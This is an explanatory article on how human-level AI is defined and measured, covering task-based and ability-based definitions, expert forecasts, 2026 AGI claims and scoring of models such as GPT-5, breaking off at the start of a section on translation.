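# The intellectual tasks a human-level AI would have to perform, from translation to scientific research

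## What "human level" means and how work is divided into tasks

Human-level AI is AI that matches people at intellectual work, such as translating a contract, keeping a company's books or planning an experiment. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions, most of them close to this one. The founders of AI research had roughly this goal in the 1950s, but for decades few people needed a precise definition because no system came close to meeting it. By September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia were both speaking of AGI as having arrived. Whether they were right depends on which people an AI has to match, and at which work.

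### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task, such as reconciling a bank account, is a unit of work with a recognisable result. A job is one person's post with one employer. An occupation is the set of tasks that one kind of worker does for pay. Two accountants at different firms hold two jobs in the same occupation, and they probably spend different amounts of time on each of its tasks.

The standard inventory of these bundles is O\*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a database in which the US Department of Labor describes about 900 occupations by their tasks and the skills and abilities they require. For automotive engineering technicians (code 17-3027.01), Singulariki, a website built on O\*NET data, lists tasks such as analysing test data for vehicle parts, reading blueprints and schematics, and setting up mechanical, hydraulic or electric test equipment to an engineer's specification.

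Analysing the data and reading the drawings are intellectual tasks. A person could do them at any desk, and so could software that had the files. Setting up the equipment takes hands. "Intellectual work" leaves out manual occupations such as dishwashing, and it also leaves out the physical part of mixed occupations like this one. So an AI could do every intellectual task a technician does and the employer would still need somebody to connect the hoses. (The line isn't perfectly clean. A technician who hears a pump labouring has learned something about the test data that isn't in the file.)

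Researchers who want to know how much of an occupation AI can do have two main ways of finding out, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, in 2017, had AI experts judge whether whole occupations could be automated. Other researchers judge each task separately and add up the results, weighting each task by its importance in O\*NET:

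share of the occupation = (total weight of the tasks AI can do) ÷ (total weight of all its tasks)

Suppose the technician had only the tasks just named, with invented weights of 4 for the data, 4 for the drawings and 5 for the equipment. An AI that could handle the data and the drawings but not the equipment would score 8/13, about 62%. An expert judging the occupation as a whole would say it can't be automated. Both answers are correct because the first measures the share of tasks an AI can do and the second whether it can do all of them. Much of the disagreement about human-level AI comes from the same difference.

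O\*NET is a rough basis for such calculations. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, note that the Department of Labor updates it infrequently and relies on small survey samples, so a task that workers took up last year may well be missing. Besides task lists, OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* considers describing work by the abilities workers need (the starting point for definitions of AGI by mental ability) or by the questions in professional licensing exams. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that exam writers take for granted that test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A human who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also remember what a client asked for an hour ago, but this has to be checked separately for an AI.

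### Definitions that make work the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage, in which an AI passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample list, which he used again in a lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson 2008), has 22 jobs from a catalogue of more than 1,500. It includes paralegal, proofreader and geographer, but eight of the jobs are plainly manual, such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer.

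Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that his test was far too hard, and his reply was that humans do all of those things. Humans do them collectively, but no individual does them all. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, likewise doubts that any single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It also reports that Nilsson refined the test to count the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer has done so. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) took a practical goal for the field from Nilsson's 2005 paper. That paper's abstract sets a lower threshold than the test, saying human-level AI implies that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn and be taught to do these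 tasks, instead of thousands of special-purpose ones.

OpenAI's charter sets a similar threshold, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of tasks, and it doesn't exclude manual work. In April 2026, Altman restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which still included AGI but didn't define it.

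*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how general a system is from how well it performs, and grades performance against adults who have the relevant skill. The lowest level, "emerging", is about that of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To earn a grade as a general system, an AI has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

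Surveys of experts also need definitions, since a forecast is of little use if respondents have different events in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses two. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and for both, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

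The most exact definition of AGI, and one of the newest, comes from an April and May 2026 survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

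### Which human, how much of the work, and at what price

The definitions differ on the reference human, the person or group an AI has to match. The median adult is a low bar for most professional work and couldn't, for example, translate a Finnish contract. The best person in each field is a very high bar that nearly all working professionals fail to meet. Experienced professionals fall between the two, and most of the work-based definitions set their standard somewhere in that range. In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Nielsen (2023) argues for average unaided performance as the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system. This seems sensible for that purpose, since the realistic alternative to the AI is usually an ordinary worker. A footnote by the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly describes its AGI question as about beating "the top human performance",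 which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

Researchers can also measure AI against a standard of acceptable work instead of against humans, as Nilsson did. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, with experienced workers as judges. They forecast that by 2030 AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality", a standard an AI could meet while remaining worse than every good professional.

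Forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on the share of tasks it must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

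Only some definitions of human-level AI limit its cost. Grace and colleagues require the machine to be cheaper than a worker, and the Forecasting Research Institute allows it to cost up to five times as much, while OpenAI's charter and *Levels of AGI* don't mention price. Under the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing capacity. None of these definitions sets a minimum speed, although a slow system that ties up expensive hardware will usually be too expensive to meet the ones that limit cost.

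A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose intellectual tasks make up 60% of paid work, measured by wages, and the system does no physical work. It does 95% of the intellectual tasks acceptably. It beats the median professional on 90% of them and the 90th-percentile professional on 40%, and it costs half as much as a worker.

| Definition | Reference human | Work required | Price limit | Verdict |
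| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | None; acceptable work | All ordinary jobs | None | Fails, with at most 14 of the 22 sample jobs |
| Nilsson's abstract (Adams and colleagues) | None; acceptable work | Most paid tasks | None | Passes, with 57% |
| Charter (OpenAI), read as the median professional | Median professional | Most valuable work | None | Passes, with 54% |
| Charter, read as the 90th percentile | Strong professional | Most valuable work | None | Fails, with 24% |
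| *Levels of AGI* | Skilled adults | Most non-physical tasks | None | "Competent" AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation | Five times human cost | Fails on quality |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than a worker | Fails |

Each percentage is the system's success rate multiplied by 60%, the share of work that is intellectual, so a 95% success rate gives 57%. If intellectual tasks were only half of paid work, the same system would fail to meet the charter's standard on either reading.

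An improved version of the system might beat the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of intellectual tasks in every occupation but cost eight times as much as a worker. *Levels of AGI* would class it as an "expert" AGI, and it would meet the stricter reading of the charter. It would still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but now only because of its price. A 40% cut in the price of computing would lower its cost to 4.8 times a worker's, and it would then count as AGI under that definition with no change in its abilities.

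### Why experts gave two dates for nearly the same event

Forecasts also depend on how "human level" is defined. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations becoming fully automatable until 2116.

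The gap between the answers to the two questions is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The gap was over sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, whose answers gave even odds of full automation within 122 years.

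Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Different groups answered the two questions, and the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular cases may lead people to give later dates. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also guess that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

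The guess about physical work fits poorly with the last occupations respondents named. The largest group, 91 answers, fell under computing and mathematics, and the next largest, 77, under the sciences. Confusion with adoption looks more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question expressly rules out deployment as a requirement. If specialists reviewing the survey can read it that way, respondents hurrying through a questionnaire could too. Respondents thinking about an occupation may also consider things that a list of tasks omits, such as noticing which task needs doing next or being accountable for the result. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

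The format of a question affected the answers almost as much as its subject did. Respondents who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

The predicted dates are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. An internal model had generated the proof, and a second model had formalised and verified it.

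In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected it in 2047. The panel's agreement could lag behind what systems can do. These dates may also be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was already at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had predicted too little progress and superforecasters even less.

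People closer to the technology expect much more of AI, at least in their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Part of that difference must come from the jobs themselves, since few people at an AI company do physical work such as driving trucks.

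### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On a call that day, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the age of AGI, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026). Brockman thought people would look back on roughly this moment as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and announced that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) also reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and his posts mentioned 400,000 more on the way. OpenAI's chief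 executive, Sam Altman, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was at best a very badly defined term.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared the evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. One source of evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But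 the organisers warn that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

The comparison is less complete in other areas. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and Astra had not been tested on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society also cautions against combining the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

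Researchers who accept the word "general" still disagree about whether it applies to today's systems. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do, even if badly. On this view generality and skill are separate, and a pocket calculator is superhuman without being general. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would learn better from far less text. Neither standard is about jobs, so a system could meet either one and fail the employment test, or the reverse.

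Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject the term "AGI". They call it a vague signifier whose definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build AGI, and they cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. The example is strong because a company could earn that much with a narrow product. Results like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 count against their further suggestion that a chatbot is proficient at only one thing, predicting words. But their criticism of the term is reasonable, and the September announcements, which gave no definition, support it. The criticism is much weaker against the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a price, and which an evaluator could apply to Astra one occupation at a time.

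## The mental abilities that all intellectual jobs draw on

Testing an AI on every task in about 900 occupations would take a very long time, and some of the tasks would change before the testing was over. An alternative is to test the abilities the tasks require. A translator and a tax accountant do very different work, but both have to understand what they read and remember what a client asked for last month. An AI with every ability a task requires should be able to do the task, even if nobody has tested it on that task. So testing ten or twenty abilities might replace testing thousands of tasks, if the list of abilities is complete and a test score means the same thing for an AI as for a person, though neither is certain.

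### How psychologists found the abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests that look unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the pattern has held up across populations and cultures, and that a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

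Factor analysis is the method that psychologists use to find such factors. It starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a smaller number of underlying quantities that could account for them. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. The correlation is 0.7 between the two knowledge tests, 0.7 between the two reasoning tests, and 0.3 between any knowledge test and any reasoning test. (These numbers are invented.) The one combination that captures the most variation is the sum of all four scores, which accounts for 57.5% of it. The next is the knowledge scores minus the reasoning scores, which accounts for another 27.5%. Differences within each pair make up the remaining 15%. So four scores per person reduce, without much loss, to a general level and a balance between knowing things and working things out.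 (Strictly, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis with simpler arithmetic.)

Raymond Cattell called the two sides of that balance crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about new problems. He and John Horn developed this into a theory of several broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 sets of test data that arranged mental abilities in three levels. As *Giftedness* describes them, over 70 narrow abilities sit at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. Cattell and Horn didn't accept a single factor at the top, but Kevin McGrew combined the two theories in 1997 into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which in a later version has 16 broad abilities. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* traces the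 merger to consultations, which began by chance, between Carroll, Horn and the people who wrote the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests.

Psychologists still argue about whether g is a real thing in the head or only a useful summary. Krakauer lists several theories that explain why test scores correlate without assuming a common cause. In one, each test draws on many small processes, some of which other tests also use. For listing abilities, this dispute matters less than the fact that factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. An ability that every adult has to the same degree adds nothing to the correlations, so it can't show up as a factor. An employer choosing between human applicants can ignore such abilities because every applicant has them, but an AI may lack them.

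### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC theory to specify which human abilities an AI would have to match. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and divided those points among narrower abilities. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

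| Ability | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
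| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, spatial reasoning | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

AI researchers say a system has a jagged profile when its abilities are far above people's in some respects and below them in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that in a person would suggest a rare neurological condition.

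GPT-5 scored zero on three kinds of memory: linking things together (such as a client's preferences, applied unprompted weeks later), remembering the gist of events, and remembering exact wording. It failed because a model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so each new session starts from the same place. Users get round this by giving the model the whole history of a project every time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". This one uses a large working memory in place of the missing long-term one, and they expect it to break down on work that builds up context over days or weeks, as when a bookkeeper gets to know an awkward supplier.

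Searching the web is another contortion, because it makes up for unreliable recall. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluent retrieval and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions that a model may decline to answer. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.) On vision, the same article reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, against a human average of 88.9%, and that the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video obeyed the laws of physics.

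Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. The weights within each ability are also choices, and they have some odd results. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as musical judgement. Planning plainly matters more than that in most jobs, though the weight may be defensible in an inventory of the human mind.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a strength of this approach to defining AGI is that psychologists had fixed the list of abilities before anyone tested an AI on it, so a developer can't quietly drop memory after seeing the results. The paper also finds that the definition leaves open whether an AI passes if it performs only when prompted. This matters for work because much of a professional's value lies in noticing what needs doing before anybody asks.

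### Which average to take

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 out of 100, so their arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, written as fractions, and takes the tenth root:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%.

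Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. As p decreases, low scores have more influence on the average, until only the lowest score counts. Fourati computes the average for every p from −1 to 1 and then takes the mean of the results, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

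The 24% depends on the number Fourati substitutes for zero. A true zero would make the result zero for every p at or below 0, so he replaces zeros with one in a million, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0. (He also starts from a total of 58%, a point above the published one.) If he used one in a hundred, his method would give GPT-5 about 36%. No realistic memory test could distinguish a score of one in a million from one in a hundred, so the difference between 24% and 36% comes from the choice of replacement value and not from anything GPT-5 can do. Fourati finds support in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. But ARC-AGI-2 mainly tests reasoning, one of the ten abilities, and the near match could easily be a coincidence.

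His complaint about the arithmetic mean still holds, at least for work in which abilities depend on each other. The arithmetic mean would suit a workload in which each task needed just one ability and all ten came up equally often. If the scores are treated as success rates, GPT-5 would complete 57% of that workload. The geometric mean, or simply the lowest score, is more accurate when every task needs every ability. Real jobs fall between these extremes, and they differ in which abilities they need. A translator of unrelated one-page letters could mostly do without long-term memory, and certainly without rhythm. A psychotherapist who forgot every client between sessions couldn't do the job. A sensible score for a particular job would therefore leave out the abilities it doesn't use and drop sharply if any of the others were seriously weak. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an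 AI could score 90% overall and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

### Scores for 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published scores on these ten abilities for a model released in 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' results website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used the 2025 scores.

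The 57% score must be too low for the best current systems. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", the ability to infer unstated rules from simple feedback, but GPT-6 Astra did something close to this almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score depended on software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This looks like a capability contortion that worked, at least for the length of a puzzle, but it is little evidence about whether Astra could remember a client for a year.

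Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that he expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent, to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He thought the systems of that time were superhuman at reading and recalling information, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

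### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an alternative list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The list draws on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as intelligence testing. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

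Burnell and colleagues' list differs from CHC theory in its treatment of attention and speed. CHC has no broad ability for attention, as *How do we measure attention?* points out, and treats it as a property of several other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of ten abilities, but Burnell and colleagues don't consider it a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately for every faculty. Researchers can evidently derive different lists from the same human minds, which is a reason not to rely much on any total.

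Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training and having an independent party check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. Plot, for each faculty, the percentage of people that the AI outperforms.

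The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. This is a much lower bar than the skilled adults of *Levels of AGI*, and an AI could beat the median of this group on all ten faculties without being able to translate a contract. In another way it's a demanding bar, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. (They are related, so the real share is larger.)

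Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems. They couldn't have scored real models properly, because several of the faculties lacked good tests. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues see web search as a way of hiding a weakness, whereas the DeepMind protocol tests the whole system, including any tools it comes with. Burnell and colleagues admit that this has a drawback. If an AI can look up the date of a battle, a question meant to test its memory tests its ability to search instead. That spoils the test for somebody who wants to know how a model thinks, but an employer has less reason to mind, because human workers such as accountants also look things up.

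### From abilities to jobs

*Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), by Songül Tolan and colleagues, links work tasks to the mental abilities they require, and those abilities to AI benchmarks. For example, checking an invoice against a contract requires comprehension and working memory, and researchers have benchmarks for both. Progress on those benchmarks then counts towards the task, even if no benchmark exists for checking invoices. The weakness of this method is that every link depends on someone's judgement about which abilities a task or benchmark requires.

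In August 2026 a team based mainly at the University of Cambridge built a more elaborate version (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*). The team began with 18 capabilities, such as working memory, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). They collected 19,576 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate from 0 to 5 how much of each capability every question demanded. The two models' ratings didn't agree for attention or for remembering to do things later, so the team dropped both capabilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups because it's impossible to distinguish demands that always occur together.

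With the demands in hand, the team could estimate a system's capabilities from the questions it got right. For each capability, a margin gives the difference between what the system has and what the question needs:

margin = capability − demand

A statistical model combines the margins, giving extra weight to the smallest, and turns the result into a probability of answering correctly. Researchers can work backwards from a system's actual answers to find the capabilities that would best explain them.

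The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, several of them small or old by the time the study came out. They had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, doing best on factual memory, language and social cognition, and worst on action planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The best systems were well ahead of the others in planning and control but only slightly ahead in knowledge. For action planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the runner-up 2.37. Comparisons between capabilities need some care, because a demand of 4 on memory isn't necessarily as hard to meet as a demand of 4 on social cognition.

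In the other half of the study, 410 employees in six domains, from warehouse work to programming, picked the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language and three kinds of memory (for facts, for procedures and for the task at hand) received the most points for nearly every activity. Lower-ranked capabilities differed between domains, with reading emotions receiving more points in hospitality and finding one's way receiving more in warehouses.

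This is the best direct evidence that different jobs draw on the same abilities, although the method probably exaggerates the overlap. The activities were broad ones like "problem solving" and "decision making", which sound alike in any trade. People also can't easily report on automatic mental processes. Few employees chose keeping track of hidden objects, for example, though a warehouse worker couldn't do the job without it.

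Prunty and colleagues combined the two halves by taking a geometric mean of each system's capabilities, weighted by the employees' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The other systems ranked in much the same order across activities, except for social ones such as building rapport. After also accounting for each activity's importance, the team ranked researching, administration and analysing data as the best places to start using AI.

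These scores rank systems but can't show that any system is good enough, because the employees rated how much each capability matters, not how much of it the work requires. A bookkeeper and a tax adviser might each give planning 30 points out of 100, even if the tax adviser needs far more of it. Even the top-ranked system might therefore fail at all 18 activities. The study also tested models mostly on text and without the notes, planning software and other tools they have in practice, so an agent built on the same model could do considerably better.

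### Tests built for people

Davis's criticism of professional exams, that their writers take basic human abilities for granted, also applies to intelligence tests. When a person repeats seven digits backwards, a psychologist can infer something about how they will cope with a complicated meeting, because the two abilities are correlated in people. An AI might repeat the digits perfectly but lose track of the meeting. Prunty and colleagues add that human tests are short and well known, so a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in training. It can then pass a test of theory of mind by recognising the type of story, without working out what the characters believe.

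Hendrycks and colleagues test the narrow abilities one by one, including many that seem trivial for people. They advise evaluators to reword questions or write new ones so that an AI can't rely on memorised answers. Burnell and colleagues propose keeping questions private, which is a stronger safeguard. Neither precaution shows that an AI's score on one ability predicts how well it will do at anything else, as a century of data has shown for people.

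The Cambridge method comes closer, since it estimates capabilities from thousands of varied questions, but there is still little evidence that it works. Prunty and colleagues invented 20 artificial test-takers with known capabilities, simulated their answers, and recovered their relative strengths and weaknesses with a correlation of 0.92. They generated and analysed the answers with the same statistical model, so the exercise can't show that real systems fail in the way the model assumes. Gemini 3 Flash was also both a rater of the questions and one of the six systems tested. The team argues that applying a rubric written by people is a different task from answering the question, which is reasonable but not quite conclusive.

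Tests designed for humans can also make an AI look worse than it is. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, enough to beat most people. In another test, enlarging the puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse. In both cases, the models probably had trouble with seeing rather than reasoning. An AI with this weakness might do badly with scanned receipts but well with the same figures in a spreadsheet.

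An AI may also do a job in a different way than people do. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures, while Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often succeed at coding by statistical pattern matching. Judging an AI by the abilities people need for a job could therefore rule out a system that does the job well. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and they advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job from start to finish.

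## Translation

A translator rewrites a text in another language so that it serves the same purpose for new readers. Almost all of this work is intellectual. Researchers have an unusually long record of comparing machines with professional translators because a yearly competition called WMT (now the Conference on Machine Translation) has run since 2006.

### What translators and interpreters do

Suppose a company is moving an employee to Berlin and sends a translator the German lease on her flat. Before writing anything, the translator reads the whole lease and the client's brief, which says what the translation is for. Plain English is enough if the employee only wants to know what she is signing, but a translation for a court has to follow every clause closely, including the badly drafted ones.

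The translator also has to resolve ambiguities. "Kaution" can mean a tenant's deposit or a defendant's bail, and in a lease it obviously means the deposit. But if a clause gives a right to "the owner" and the flat has two owners, the translator has to ask the client or find English that is equally vague. Terms need to be consistent, because a reader who sees "deposit" in clause 3 and "security" in clause 9 may think she owes two payments. Tone depends on the brief too, including whether to use "tenant" or "lessee" and "must" or "shall".

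After drafting, the translator checks the English against the German for omissions and wrong numbers, then reads the English alone to check that it reads like a lease. Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the translation. In Germany, a sworn translator signs and stamps it to certify that it is correct and complete.

Interpreters translate speech and can't revise. A consecutive interpreter listens for a few minutes, takes notes and then speaks. A simultaneous interpreter talks while the speaker is talking, usually a few seconds behind. In German the main verb may come at the end of a long sentence, so a simultaneous interpreter has to guess it or stall.

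### The box in the pen

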